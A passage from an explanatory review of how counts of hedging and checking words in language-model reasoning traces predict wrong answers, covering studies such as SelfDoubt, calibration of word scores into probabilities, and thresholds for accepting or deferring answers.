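| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Omni-MATH | 69.1% | −0.14 | 2.0% | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Humanity's Last Exam | 8.6% | −0.10 | 1.0% | 0.60 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Humanity's Last Exam | 9.2% | −0.04 | 0.2% | 0.54 |

The variance explained is the square of the correlation. The AUROC column is an estimate that assumes hedging rates follow bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers. AUROC is useful here because a correlation with a right-or-wrong outcome shrinks when one of the two outcomes is rare. Hedging separates right answers from wrong ones about equally well for Claude on Omni-MATH and DeepSeek on the exam, even though the correlations are −0.14 and −0.10. Claude's correlation of −0.04 on the exam could be due to chance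 (p = 0.06).

In the best of the four cases, when a right answer is paired with a wrong one, the right answer has the less hedged trace about two times out of three. Some of this difference may only reflect how hard the problems were. DeepSeek solved 82% of the easiest tier of Omni-MATH and 67% of the hardest, and it may have hedged more on the harder tiers. Calculating the correlation separately for each tier would have tested this.

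The word list may also have weakened the correlation. It includes "should", "would", "often" and "rather", which frequently express no doubt in mathematics, and it lacks "guess" and "stuck". On Omni-MATH problems, DeepSeek's answers were right about 30% of the time when the trace contained "guess" and about 63% of the time when it contained "could", which is on the list. The average was 72.5%. A list made for reasoning traces might predict errors better than this one.

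Both models date from early 2025, so their accuracy on these benchmarks doesn't indicate how accurate current models are. The correlations may not hold for newer models either, because those models fail on different problems and may hedge differently.

### Twenty-five words that go with errors

The study also started from the errors and looked for words associated with them. For each word common enough in all four sets of traces, the researchers divided the accuracy of the answers whose traces contained it by the average accuracy. They then picked the 25 "harmful" words most strongly and consistently associated with errors.

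Only a few of the 25 words express doubt, mainly "guess", "stuck", "likely", "probably" and "possibly". "Hard" and "complexity" describe the problem. The rest include "four", "positions", "combination", "constraints", "called" and "per". Several of these probably predict errors because they reflect the problem's subject, as "triangle" did in the invented geometry example. Words such as "positions" and "combination" are common in counting problems, and both models did worst on discrete mathematics, at 58% and 55%, compared with 78% and 76% on algebra.

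The full list of harmful words has more than a hundred entries and ends with "on", "an", "be" and "not". A word like "an" can make the list without expressing doubt, because longer traces are more likely to contain any given word, and longer traces on Omni-MATH were more often wrong.

No booster reliably predicted a correct answer. "Certain" was among the harmful words, although it often just means "particular". Only "so" was associated with above-average accuracy in all four sets, and the researchers attributed this to chance. The words with the highest average accuracy were mathematical ones such as "equation", "solve" and "therefore", partly because both models did better on the exam's mathematics questions than on most of its other subjects. The minimum frequency probably excluded rare boosters such as "undoubtedly", so this was not a full test of boosters, but the results don't support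 subtracting hedges from boosters to find errors.

### How well the words predict errors

The researchers trained a small neural network to predict from the 25 words whether an answer was right. They tested it on equal numbers of right and wrong answers and summarised the result with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. Let *TP* be the right answers that the network calls right, *TN* the wrong answers it calls wrong, *FP* the wrong answers it calls right and *FN* the right answers it calls wrong:

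$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

An MCC of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than chance. On the exam, the network correctly classified 46 of 70 right answers and 40 of 70 wrong ones, which is 61% overall and gives an MCC of 0.229. On Omni-MATH, it classified 68% of answers correctly, with an MCC of 0.354. Random guessing would get 50% on either test. Both results come from a single training run, and the exam result is based on only 140 answers. The margin of error for the exam is about 53% to 69% in accuracy, or roughly 0.07 to 0.39 in MCC.

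A much simpler rule did nearly as well. It predicts a wrong answer if the trace contains any of the five most harmful words, which include "complexity", "guess", "stuck" and "hard". Its MCC was 0.215 on the exam and 0.305 on Omni-MATH.

The rule's usefulness depends on the share of answers that are right, which in practice isn't half. On Omni-MATH, it flagged 61% of the wrong answers and 31% of the right ones. Since about 71% of all answers were right, it would flag about 400 out of 1,000, and more than half of those would be right. Of the other 600, 81% would be right, a useful gain over 71% if someone can check or discard the 400 flagged answers. On the exam, where only 9% of answers were right, a user who accepted only the unflagged ones would still get a wrong answer 86% of the time.

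### Did the words pass a test on new material?

The network also seemed to work on a benchmark it had not trained on. It reached an MCC of 0.239 when trained on the exam and tested on Omni-MATH, and 0.263 when the two were swapped. The researchers conclude that the signal from these words generalises.

The word selection weakens this conclusion. Words were included because they were associated with errors on both benchmarks, so answers from the "new" benchmark helped determine the network's inputs, even though the network did not learn its word weights there. The paper does not mention excluding test answers from the word selection, so the results within each benchmark may also be too high.

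The size of the problem is hard to judge. Omni-MATH has thousands of graded answers, so chance alone is unlikely to explain why traces with "guess" or "stuck" were so much less accurate there. The exam has few right answers, so its estimates for individual words are very rough. For DeepSeek, traces with "guess" were 0.69 ± 0.29 times as accurate as average. A cleaner test would choose the words using Omni-MATH alone and fix the list before looking at the exam results. The correlations for hedged sentences are weak, but they are a fairer estimate of how well a certainty score can predict correct answers, because the researchers took that list from linguistics.

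### An uneven comparison with stated confidence

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues report that elicited confidence did far worse than the words, with MCCs of 0.085 on the exam and 0.065 on Omni-MATH. The paper's text describes this baseline as a simple threshold on the stated confidence. According to the results table in its appendix, however, a program randomly called each answer right or wrong, with the model's stated confidence as the probability of "right" (95% if the model had stated 95%).

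This method gives an overconfident model a low score even if its confidence ranks the answers well. Suppose a model states 95% confidence for all of 100 right answers and 90% for all of 100 wrong ones. Its confidence separates the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. The weighted coin would still label about 95 of the right answers and 90 of the wrong ones as right, for an MCC of only 0.095. On the exam, the coin labeled 139 of the 140 answers as right, as expected from two models that almost always state high confidence.

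The network, by contrast, had learned its cutoff between right and wrong answers from graded examples. A fair comparison would either fit a threshold for the stated confidence on the same graded answers or report the AUROC of both methods. The published results show that nobody should take these models' stated confidence literally, but they don't show that word counts identify wrong answers better.

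### Short explanations of classroom labels

In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on newer models and a different kind of text. They asked GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet to label what teachers were doing, such as restating a student's words or pressing for a reason, in transcripts of mathematics lessons. They also asked for a concise explanation of each label. The researchers compared 30,300 of these labels with those of human experts and ran LIWC on the explanations. Because the models wrote the explanations on request to justify their labels, the results may not hold for reasoning traces.

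Explanations of wrong labels contained more tentative words, such as "might" and "could", and more "insight" words, such as "think" and "know". Causal words such as "because" were slightly more common in explanations of right labels, at 0.18 per 100 words against 0.12 for wrong labels. The median explanation for right answers in one category was about 22 words long. At that length, the higher rate is only about one causal word in every 25 explanations.

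An example in the paper shows why it is important to read word-list matches in context. The paper presents an explanation by Gemini 2.5 Pro as a case where the wording behind a wrong label reveals the model's uncertainty. In the explanation, the teacher clarifies the idea that "the measurement might not be the whole volume". Here "might" is part of the idea being discussed in the classroom and doesn't express doubt about the label. Insight words have the same problem, because "thinking" in a description of a lesson often refers to the students' thinking. Some of the difference between right and wrong labels may therefore reflect what happened in the lesson.

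Ahtisham and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict from an explanation whether the label was right, and it reached an F-score of 0.83. Putting every explanation in the class it was detecting would give an F-score of 0.70, because the published precision, recall and accuracy imply that this class made up about 54% of the test set.

The classifier used the explanations' whole vocabulary, and some of its most predictive words were unrelated to doubt. For the label "restating", "verbatim" was associated with correct answers and "clarify" with wrong ones, since a teacher who clarifies a remark is doing more than restating it. The classifier may also have succeeded partly by detecting which label the model had chosen, because some labels are more reliable than others. When each label had its own classifier, the F-score was 0.86 for "pressing for accuracy" but only 0.48 for "pressing for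 reasoning".

The study assigned explanations to the training and test sets at random, although several models had labelled the same utterances, so the same utterance could appear in both sets. Anyone who tests a certainty score on several traces per question should keep all traces of one question in the same set.

### When wrong answers carry no hedge

Short factual answers contain much less hedging to count. Sadi and colleagues asked five open-weight models 142 questions, once in full and once with a key detail missing, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?". Human raters, rather than a word list, judged whether each answer was hedged. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. But 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge, and the raters' three-level code separated right from wrong answers with an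 AUROC of only 0.56.

The two results are consistent once ties are counted. Raters marked 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones as hedged. If we pick one wrong answer and one right answer at random, neither is hedged in 67% of pairs and both are in another 3%, so hedging can't be used to distinguish them in about 70% of pairs. In this data, a hedge is a moderately good warning that an answer is wrong, but most wrong answers have no hedge.

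The raters did not count weak hedges such as "likely". A word list that includes them might flag more of the errors, or it might only flag more correct answers.

This study controls for difficulty better than the one on reasoning traces. In a regression that adjusted for differences between questions and between models, the odds of a hedge were still 2.45 times as high for wrong answers as for right ones, so hedging was not merely a sign that the question was hard. But removing the key detail raised the error rate from 39.1% to 52.0% of attempted answers, while the share of wrong answers with a hedge rose only from 22.3% to 27.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. The models often asked for the missing detail, but when they guessed instead, their wording rarely showed that they were guessing.

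### A word count against an attention signal

*Smart Picks in the Dark* tests its count of "wait", "but" and similar expressions less directly, by using it to choose training problems. The researchers wanted to improve a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, without needing a checked answer to every mathematics problem. They had the model attempt each problem and ranked the problems by the number of listed expressions in the trace. They obtained checked answers for the 29.3% with the highest counts and dropped the 42.1% with the lowest as too easy. For the rest, they trained the model using the answer it gave most often.

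Their own method, PivotTrace, ranks the problems by attention instead. Attention is the weight a model places on earlier words as it writes new ones. PivotTrace counts the points in a trace that later text keeps returning to, on the theory that these mark changes of direction. The table shows the average test accuracy after training.

| How the problems were ranked | Mathematics | Other subjects |
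|---|---|---|
| At random | 46.4% | 61.2% |
| Entropy (spread of the token probabilities) | 47.6% | 61.2% |
| Word count | 47.6% | 63.4% |
| Attention (PivotTrace) | 49.5% | 64.9% |

The attention signal beat the word count on all nine benchmarks, but the word count did respectably for a method that uses only the text. In mathematics, it gained 1.2 points over random choice, compared with 3.1 for PivotTrace. In other subjects, it gained 2.2 points, compared with 3.7. The word count also matched entropy in mathematics, beat it in other subjects, and did better than ranking by trace length alone.

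The trained models differ by a few points, and the tables give no margins of error. They also don't show how often the count identifies a wrong answer. A ranking could be good enough for choosing training problems, where only the broad order matters, but too crude for deciding which answers to trust.

### Turning a score into a probability

None of these word scores is a probability, although the share of hedged sentences is easy to mistake for one because it runs from 0 to 1. On Humanity's Last Exam, the median share was about 20%, but 91% of the answers were wrong.

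Converting a score into a probability requires answers that have been graded for correctness. If the score has only two values, the probability for each value is the share of answers with that value that are right. In the data of Sadi and colleagues, this is 36% for hedged answers and 60% for unhedged ones.

For a score with many values, the usual choice is a logistic curve. If *x* is the score and *p* the estimated chance that the answer is right, then:

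$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bx)}}$$

A program chooses *a* and *b* so that the curve gives high probabilities to right answers and low probabilities to wrong ones. Suppose *x* is hedge density and the program finds *a* = 1.5 and *b* = −0.25. A trace with 2 hedges per 100 words gets a 73% probability of being right, one with 6 gets 50% and one with 10 gets 27%. People often call this method Platt scaling when the score comes from a classifier.

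A curve of this shape can fit badly, for instance if accuracy drops sharply after the first hedge and then levels off. With plenty of data, researchers can instead group the answers by score and use the share of right answers in each group. With 100 answers per group, each share has a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points. Whichever method they use, researchers should fit it on one set of questions and calculate the calibration error on another.

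Fitting a logistic curve to a weak score can't make the score informative. The curve only rises or only falls, so it keeps or reverses the order of the answers and doesn't improve how well the score separates correct answers from incorrect ones. A weak score produces probabilities close to the average accuracy.

The probabilities also depend on how many answers are right in the data used for fitting. Suppose a researcher fits the curve where 70% of answers are right and then uses it where only 40% are. If the wording of right answers and of wrong answers stays the same, a standard correction replaces *p* with *p′*, where π is the old share of right answers and π′ the new one:

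$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'} - \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

An answer that had an 80% probability of being correct now has a 53% probability. The condition about wording is hard to meet, because a model may also hedge more in its right answers when questions get harder.

*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) applies this kind of correction in a system that chooses between retrieved facts and a model's own knowledge. The part that chooses was trained on facts from a database. When tested on ordinary text passages with a Llama model, it gave answers an average 49% probability of being right, but only 18% were.

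Another part of the system, which estimates whether a model's statements are true, also did worse when it was trained on one model and tested on another. Its calibration error on Llama's statements was 0.02 to 0.03 after training on Llama's statements, but 0.10 to 0.11 after training on a Qwen model's. Neither part relies on counting hedges, but a conversion fitted to word scores has the same risks.

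### A worked example of calibration

The same study also reports the accuracy of answers grouped by how they express confidence. The system guided this wording. It first had the model write notes on what it knew, then gave each note a phrase based on its estimated reliability: "I am confident" for at least 80%, "I believe" for 50% to 80%, and "I am not sure, but possibly" for anything lower. The model then wrote an answer with a part that began "As far as I know", using hedges that matched the notes.

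Pham Van and Tran don't calculate a calibration error for the answers, because the phrases in them have no numerical values. The table gives one for the Qwen model, assuming that readers take the phrases to mean a 90%, 65% or 35% chance that the answer is correct.

| Words in the answer | Answers | Right | Assumed reading | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 626 | 79.9% | 90% | 10.1 points |
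| "I believe", "likely" | 120 | 41.7% | 65% | 23.3 points |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 99 | 28.3% | 35% | 6.7 points |

Each group serves as one bin, so the expected calibration error is the average gap weighted by the number of answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \frac{626 \times 0.101 + 120 \times 0.233 + 99 \times 0.067}{845} \approx 0.12$$

The phrases are in the right order, but under these assumed readings all three make the answers sound more reliable than they are. If readers instead took "I believe" to mean 50%, the error would fall to 0.09. For the Llama model in the same study, the original readings give an error of about 0.16, so the same phrase values would not suit both models equally well.

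The calculation leaves out the 1,758 of the Qwen model's 2,603 answers, about two thirds, that contained no words of confidence or doubt. These answers were right 58.7% of the time, much less often than the confident answers but more often than the "likely" ones. If readers took them to be 90% certain too, as the experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests they might, the calibration error over all the answers would be 0.25, about twice as high as without them.

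A word score's AUROC depends on where it ranks these plain answers. On this data, a score based only on hedges ranks them equal to the confident answers and has an AUROC of 0.55. A score that also uses boosters can rank them between the hedged and confident answers, which raises the AUROC to 0.62. Ranking them above the confident answers would lower it to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

Boosters were therefore useful here, although Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found none that worked in reasoning traces. Boosters probably worked here because the system had estimated how reliable each note was before the model wrote "I am confident". Without such an estimate, a model may use the same phrase out of habit.

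The safest way to fit probabilities is to treat texts with no listed words as a separate group and use the graded answers to estimate how often that group is correct. The absence of listed words may be more informative in a long trace, where a model has many chances to hedge, and SelfDoubt's results suggest that traces without any hedge are usually right.

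## Weighing doubt against checking to accept or defer answers

SelfDoubt is the most fully developed use of word counts on reasoning traces. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey presented it in *SELFDOUBT* in April 2026, and the machine-learning conference ICML lists the paper for 2026. The method weighs words of doubt against words that signal a check, such as "verify" or "recheck", on the assumption that a doubt matters less if the model goes on to test it. It then adds the confidence the model reports when asked, and uses the total to decide whether to accept the answer or defer, which means withholding the answer and passing the question to a person or a stronger model.

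### Two word lists for every model

The researchers built the word lists by asking four language models for 50 single words that speakers use when they are unsure and 50 that they use when testing an answer. Each model answered both requests five times. The researchers kept a word if it appeared in at least three of the five runs for at least three of the four models. This left 41 hedges and 48 checking words.

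The next step uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words and phrases, with similar numbers for similar meanings. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings match, and a value of 1 means they point in the same direction. The researchers averaged the embeddings in each group and dropped words whose similarity to the average was below 0.7, which removed only two checking words. The ten words closest to each average became the seeds. The hedge seeds include "possibly", "maybe" and "reportedly", and the checking seeds include "check", "reassess" and "prove". Some seeds can produce false matches, since "prove" occurs in any task about proofs.

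The seeds then grow into separate lists for each model. From 90 of a model's traces, the researchers collected every phrase of one to three words that occurred in at least nine of them. For each phrase *g*, they compared its similarity to the average checking seed, *c*<sub>check</sub>, with its similarity to the average hedge seed, *c*<sub>hedge</sub>:

$$\Delta(g) = \cos(g, c_{\text{check}}) - \cos(g, c_{\text{hedge}})$$

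For Grok 4.1 Fast, a phrase's similarities to checking and hedging had to differ by more than 0.10 for it to get onto a list. A phrase with similarities of 0.45 to checking and 0.70 to hedging goes on the hedging list, because the difference (checking minus hedging) is −0.25. A phrase with similarities of 0.50 and 0.46 goes on neither list, because the difference is only 0.04.

Nobody graded the 90 traces, which avoids the circularity of lists like the 25 harmful words of Vanhoyweghen and colleagues. Graded answers did influence one setting, the number of seeds. The researchers chose ten because it gave the highest average AUROC, though other numbers did almost as well.

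### The ratio and the combined score

If a trace contains *h* hedges and *v* checking expressions, the Hedge-to-Verify Ratio is:

$$\mathrm{HVR} = \frac{h}{v+1}$$

A higher ratio means more unchecked doubt. The 1 prevents division by zero when a trace contains no checking words. An invented trace on a multiple-choice question shows the calculation:

> The train probably leaves at 14:10. Perhaps the trip takes 95 minutes. Let me check: 14:10 plus 95 minutes is 15:45. Maybe the clocks change that night. The answer is C.

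The trace has three hedges and one checking expression, so the ratio is 3/(1 + 1) = 1.5. Without "Let me check" it would be 3. The phrase halves the ratio even though it concerns the addition, which was never in doubt, and all three doubts remain open. The ratio also depends on length. A trace twice as long in the same style would have six hedges and two checks, for a ratio of 6/(2 + 1) = 2.

The researchers also had the models end every answer with a confidence between 0% and 100%. To put the two numbers on one scale, they standardised each, which means expressing it as a distance from the model's average in standard deviations. With *V* for elicited confidence, μ for the averages and σ for the standard deviations, the combined score is:

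$$s = \frac{\mu_{\mathrm{HVR}} - \mathrm{HVR}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{HVR}}} + \frac{V - \mu_V}{\sigma_V}$$

Suppose that in the 90 calibration traces the ratio averages 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.6, and confidence averages 80% with a standard deviation of 10 points. The model's confidence on the train question is 90%. The ratio contributes (1.2 − 1.5)/0.6 = −0.5 and the confidence contributes (90 − 80)/10 = +1, so *s* is 0.5.

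If a trace contains no hedges, the system accepts the answer. Otherwise it accepts the answer if *s* reaches a threshold, which is 0 by default. The trace for the train question contains hedges but scores 0.5, so the system accepts C. Had the model left out "Let me check", which was attached to a calculation that was right anyway, the ratio's contribution would have been −3 and the total −2, and the system would have deferred.

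The formula printed in the paper has −μ<sub>HVR</sub> where it should have +μ<sub>HVR</sub>, if μ<sub>HVR</sub> is the average ratio, as the paper's pseudocode defines it. The wrong sign would lower every score in the example by 4. The order of the answers and the AUROC would stay the same, but a system with the default threshold would defer nearly every answer that contains a hedge.

### Traces without a hedge

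The researchers tested seven models on three benchmarks: BBH, a varied set of reasoning tasks; GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions; and MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects with up to ten options per question. Of 5,455 answers, 1,384 had a trace without a hedge, and 96.1% of these were right, compared with about 80.5% of all answers.

| Model | Text scored | Traces without a hedge | Of these, right |
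|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | full trace | 4.3% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | full trace | 9.7% | 96.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | full trace | 30.2% | 96.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | full trace | 25.7% | 96.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | thought summary | 53.3% | 98.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | thought summary | 50.9% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | thought summary | 0.9% | 57.1% |

This result is much stronger than the correlations earlier studies found for single hedges, but it applies to only a quarter of the answers. The other three quarters were right about 75% of the time, so a hedge alone is no reason to reject an answer.

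The comparison between 96.1% and 80.5% also mixes models. Claude and Grok gave 29% of all answers but 60% of those without a hedge. If they were also right more often than the other models, some of the gap comes from differences between models rather than wording. Easy questions may also account for some of the gap, partly because they tend to produce short traces with few chances to hedge.

Gemini produced only seven traces without a hedge, too few to judge the rule. Four of the seven had right answers. The researchers attribute the small number to Gemini's sparse summaries, but one would expect sparse summaries to contain fewer hedges, as Claude's and Grok's did. Another possible cause is that Gemini had the loosest threshold for hedges of the seven models (0.05, compared with 0.08 to 0.20 for the others), so its list may have included common phrases that express no doubt.

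One person then re-examined the 54 unhedged answers that had been marked wrong, and attributed 30 to faulty grading, such as marking "false" wrong because the key had "False", and 16 to ambiguous questions. The other eight were clear mistakes by the model, and counting only those as errors would raise accuracy to 99.4%. The models' average stated confidence in those eight was about 98%, so asking for confidence would not have caught them.

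The unadjusted 96.1% is the figure to use. The audit could only raise that figure, because it left out the 1,330 answers marked right, some of which may have been wrong. It also left out the hedged traces, whose accuracy might rise too if they were audited. And the printed reasoning for one of its examples of a faulty key is wrong. It uses the formula *jZ*<sub>0</sub> tan(β*d*) with β*d* = π to support a model's answer of +*j*50 ohms over the key's −*j*50, but the tangent of π is zero, so the formula gives zero, which matches neither answer. This may be a misprint, but a second auditor would probably have noticed it.

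### What the ratio adds to asking the model

For the whole range of scores, the researchers calculated the AUROC for each model on each benchmark. The average was 0.751 for the ratio, 0.745 for elicited confidence and 0.790 for the two combined. Averages over the three benchmarks show large differences between models:

| Model | Ratio | Elicited confidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.782 | 0.646 | 0.774 |
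| Qwen3 14B | 0.756 | 0.729 | 0.788 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.746 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.786 | 0.838 | 0.841 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.762 | 0.840 | 0.836 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.761 | 0.798 | 0.810 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.663 | 0.590 | 0.687 |

Nearly all the improvement over stated confidence comes from the two Qwen models and Gemini, whose stated confidence was poor. For gpt-oss-120b and Claude, word counts added almost nothing to stated confidence. Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning*, which compared nine methods in 22 languages. Methods based on token probabilities did best for smaller models, and stated confidence did best for larger ones. If this pattern continues, word counts will be most useful where nobody asked the model for its confidence.

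SelfDoubt always gives the ratio and stated confidence equal weight, but with Qwen3 4B, adding stated confidence made the results slightly worse than the ratio alone. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) recommends combining several signals and including stated confidence only after checking that it is well calibrated and adds information in that setting.

### Comparison with repeated sampling and with length

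The main rival in the paper is semantic entropy. As *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) explains, one samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same, and calculates the entropy of the groups. A second model does the grouping by judging whether two answers imply each other. In the version described in *HalluScan* (2026), *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of answers in group *k*:

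$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

If ten answers fall into groups of seven, two and one, the entropy is about 0.80 with natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten were different.

With ten samples per question, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.741, below SelfDoubt's 0.790, and used about ten times as much compute. SelfDoubt did better in 17 of the 21 combinations of model and benchmark (p = 0.001). The p-value is probably too low, because it treats the 21 results as independent although they share seven models and three sets of questions. On a second measure, the accuracy of accepted answers across all possible thresholds, the two methods tied at 0.899. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, which adds little when most answers are option letters, so it might do better on open questions.

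*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) also found weak results from sampling. Across three reasoning models and 17 tasks, agreement between samples started out weaker than elicited confidence and lagged behind it.

A much simpler method, which combines trace length with elicited confidence, came closer to SelfDoubt. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, had found that trace length predicts errors about as well as elicited confidence, and that the two complement each other. In the SelfDoubt tests, the combination reached an average AUROC of 0.775, which was 0.014 below SelfDoubt, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.15). SelfDoubt was clearly ahead on full traces but did worse than the combination in six of nine cases on thought summaries. Someone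 who has only summaries may therefore do as well by measuring their length, without building a word list.

Length works less well when the questions change. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), its AUROC for eight models was between 0.84 and 0.93 on a set of mathematics problems, but fell by 0.08 to 0.22 on benchmarks other than the one it was fitted on. SelfDoubt's word lists transfer better. When the researchers learned them from a fourth benchmark, the combined score fell by less than 0.01 for every model except Gemini, for which it fell by 0.04. This tested only the lists, though, and a threshold may transfer less well.

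### Settings that move the result

The researchers used judgment to set the thresholds that determine which phrases count as hedges or checks. For each model, they looked at the distribution of similarities and chose cutoffs that kept sensible phrases and excluded subject vocabulary. They then varied all the thresholds together, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the chosen values. The combined score's average AUROC stayed between 0.765 and 0.790, but the AUROC of the ratio alone varied by 0.126, which is half of its advantage over guessing. The chosen values gave the best result of the five settings tested, so a new user should expect a slightly lower one.

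Using only the seed words can be even worse. On MMLU-Pro, it lowered the ratio's AUROC for Claude's thought summaries from 0.834 to 0.700. The combined score hardly changed on average, because elicited confidence made up for the poorer lists. Anyone who uses the ratio alone, or the rule for traces without a hedge, therefore needs lists made for the model being scored. About 60 traces seem to be enough to build them, but 15 produced no usable list for Claude.

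The benchmarks are also narrow. The researchers describe them as multiple-choice, although some BBH tasks require a number or a sorted list of words. None requires an essay, a program or a long series of actions. The rule that unhedged text is usually right doesn't hold for short factual answers, where Sadi and colleagues found that 40% of the unhedged ones were wrong.

### Certainty or the course of the work

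The ratio divides an ordinary hedge count by a count of words that describe checking. Adding "Let me recheck the units" to a trace doesn't make it sound surer, and may make it sound less sure. The researchers tested the ratio only against whether answers were correct, so nobody knows whether readers would rank the traces' confidence in the same order as the ratio does. None of their tests replaces the ratio with a plain hedge count, so the results don't show how much the checking words contribute.

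Two studies give good reason to doubt that the checks themselves make answers right. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), when DeepSeek-R1 went on checking after it had reached an answer, only five wrong answers became right, all through changes of format. Scalena and colleagues, whose cut-off traces showed answers settling well before the end, also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the answer had settled, the model gave the same answer in 95% of cases. When they cut the trace off at that point and changed 20% of the numbers before it, the model gave the same answer in 61%. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, since in the first case the model could still rely on its intact earlier work.

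Checking words could nevertheless predict right answers if models check more when a problem is easy. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that on easier mathematics problems, models reached a first answer early and spent more of the trace reflecting on it. But *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found across ten models that more reviewing went with lower accuracy. The first paper counts only reflection that follows an answer, while the second counts any return to earlier steps. A word list can't distinguish these two kinds of checking, and SelfDoubt treats both as reassuring.

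In the second of these papers, the best predictor of errors was the share of steps in abandoned attempts, and editing those attempts out made the models more accurate. A trace with many false starts will probably contain many hedges, even if the model's confidence is high by the end. The ratio therefore seems to measure how smoothly the work went more than how certain the model was. The abstract of *SELFDOUBT* on ICML's site calls the method a "trace-level failure diagnostic", which describes it better than "certainty score" does.

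No other team appears to have replicated SelfDoubt yet. The closest independent evidence is in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, which compares right and wrong traces for the same puzzle while controlling for length and model. On a set of visual puzzles, wrong traces had 0.43 more hedges per 1,000 characters, so hard questions and long traces do not fully explain the link between hedging and errors. In a second set, on relations between things, wrong traces were marked by more repetition rather than more hedging, but each model made only five to eight errors there. The paper's word list includes "wait" and "let me reconsider", so it too mixes doubt with changes of approach.

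### Setting a threshold and watching for drift

With the default threshold, SelfDoubt's two-stage rule accepted 71% of the answers, and 90% of those were right. The published rates allow a breakdown per 1,000 answers:

| Decision | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted because the trace had no hedge | 252 | 243 | 96% |
| Accepted on the combined score | 455 | 391 | 86% |
| Deferred | 293 | 171 | 58% |

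The rule holds back 122 of the 195 wrong answers and accepts the other 73. If a review costs $4 and a wrong answer costs $40, accepting an answer makes sense only when its chance of being wrong is below 10%. Answers accepted on the combined score are wrong 14% of the time, an average cost of $5.60 per accepted answer, so reviewing them all would be cheaper. A higher threshold would accept only the highest-scoring answers.

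A threshold of 0 accepts answers whose two signals together are better than the model's average, whether that model is right 60% or 95% of the time, so it doesn't correspond to any particular error rate. Promising a specific error rate requires graded answers from the actual task. One can sort them by score, find the lowest threshold at which the accepted answers meet the target, and test it on a fresh set, because the best threshold's result on the first set is partly due to luck. The fresh set has to be fairly large. With ten errors among 200 accepted answers, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 9%. Even 60 accepted answers with no errors only show that the rate is probably below 5%.

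A system can also defer before the model has finished. *TrigReason* (2026) uses a list of hesitation phrases to decide when a small reasoning model should hand its work to a larger one. To build the list, the researchers had a larger model find the steps where the work stalled in 960 traces from two small models, then counted the common phrases and chose the final ones by hand. Such a list needs the same tests as any other, since a false match wastes computation by calling the larger model unnecessarily.

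Thresholds can go out of date if a company changes how it summarises traces, a new version of the model hedges less, or users start asking harder questions. The share of traces without a hedge gives early warning without any grading. If it jumps from 25% to 50% after an update, the first stage will accept twice as many answers, and operators should stop using it until they have graded a new sample. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey did not test how well their method withstands such changes in style.

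The score can also stop working while the share stays the same, so random samples of both accepted and deferred answers still need to be graded. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which studies a system where one model checks another's answers, treats a collapse in the accuracy gap between accepted and rejected answers as a sign that the selection can no longer be trusted. In the SelfDoubt results, this gap is about 31 points. With 100 graded answers of each kind, the margin of error is about 11 points, enough to clearly detect a drop to 10 points but not a drop to 25.

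Checking the gap every week with an ordinary significance test will eventually produce a false alarm. Sequential tests remain valid however often one checks, and risk-control methods choose a threshold that keeps the expected error below a limit. The ICML 2026 workshop *Statistical Frameworks for Uncertainty in Agentic Systems* covered both. The usual risk-control guarantees assume that new questions resemble the graded ones, so a change in the questions or the model still requires new grading.

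## Testing whether the wording reflects the model's own confidence

A certainty score can predict wrong answers without reflecting the model's confidence, because hard questions may produce both hedges and errors. Testing whether the score reflects confidence requires a separate measure of confidence. Researchers mostly use token probability, agreement across samples, or the confidence the model states when asked. Each has flaws that can make a word score look better or worse than it is.

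### Token probability

Averaging the probability of the most likely next token over a trace gives an estimate of internal confidence without any extra sampling, but that average also depends on what kind of text the model is writing.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured token certainty for five reasoning models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*. In every model, tokens containing digits, mathematical symbols or punctuation had higher average certainty than tokens from ordinary words. When a word was split into several tokens, the later tokens had higher certainty than the first, probably because the first largely determines the rest.

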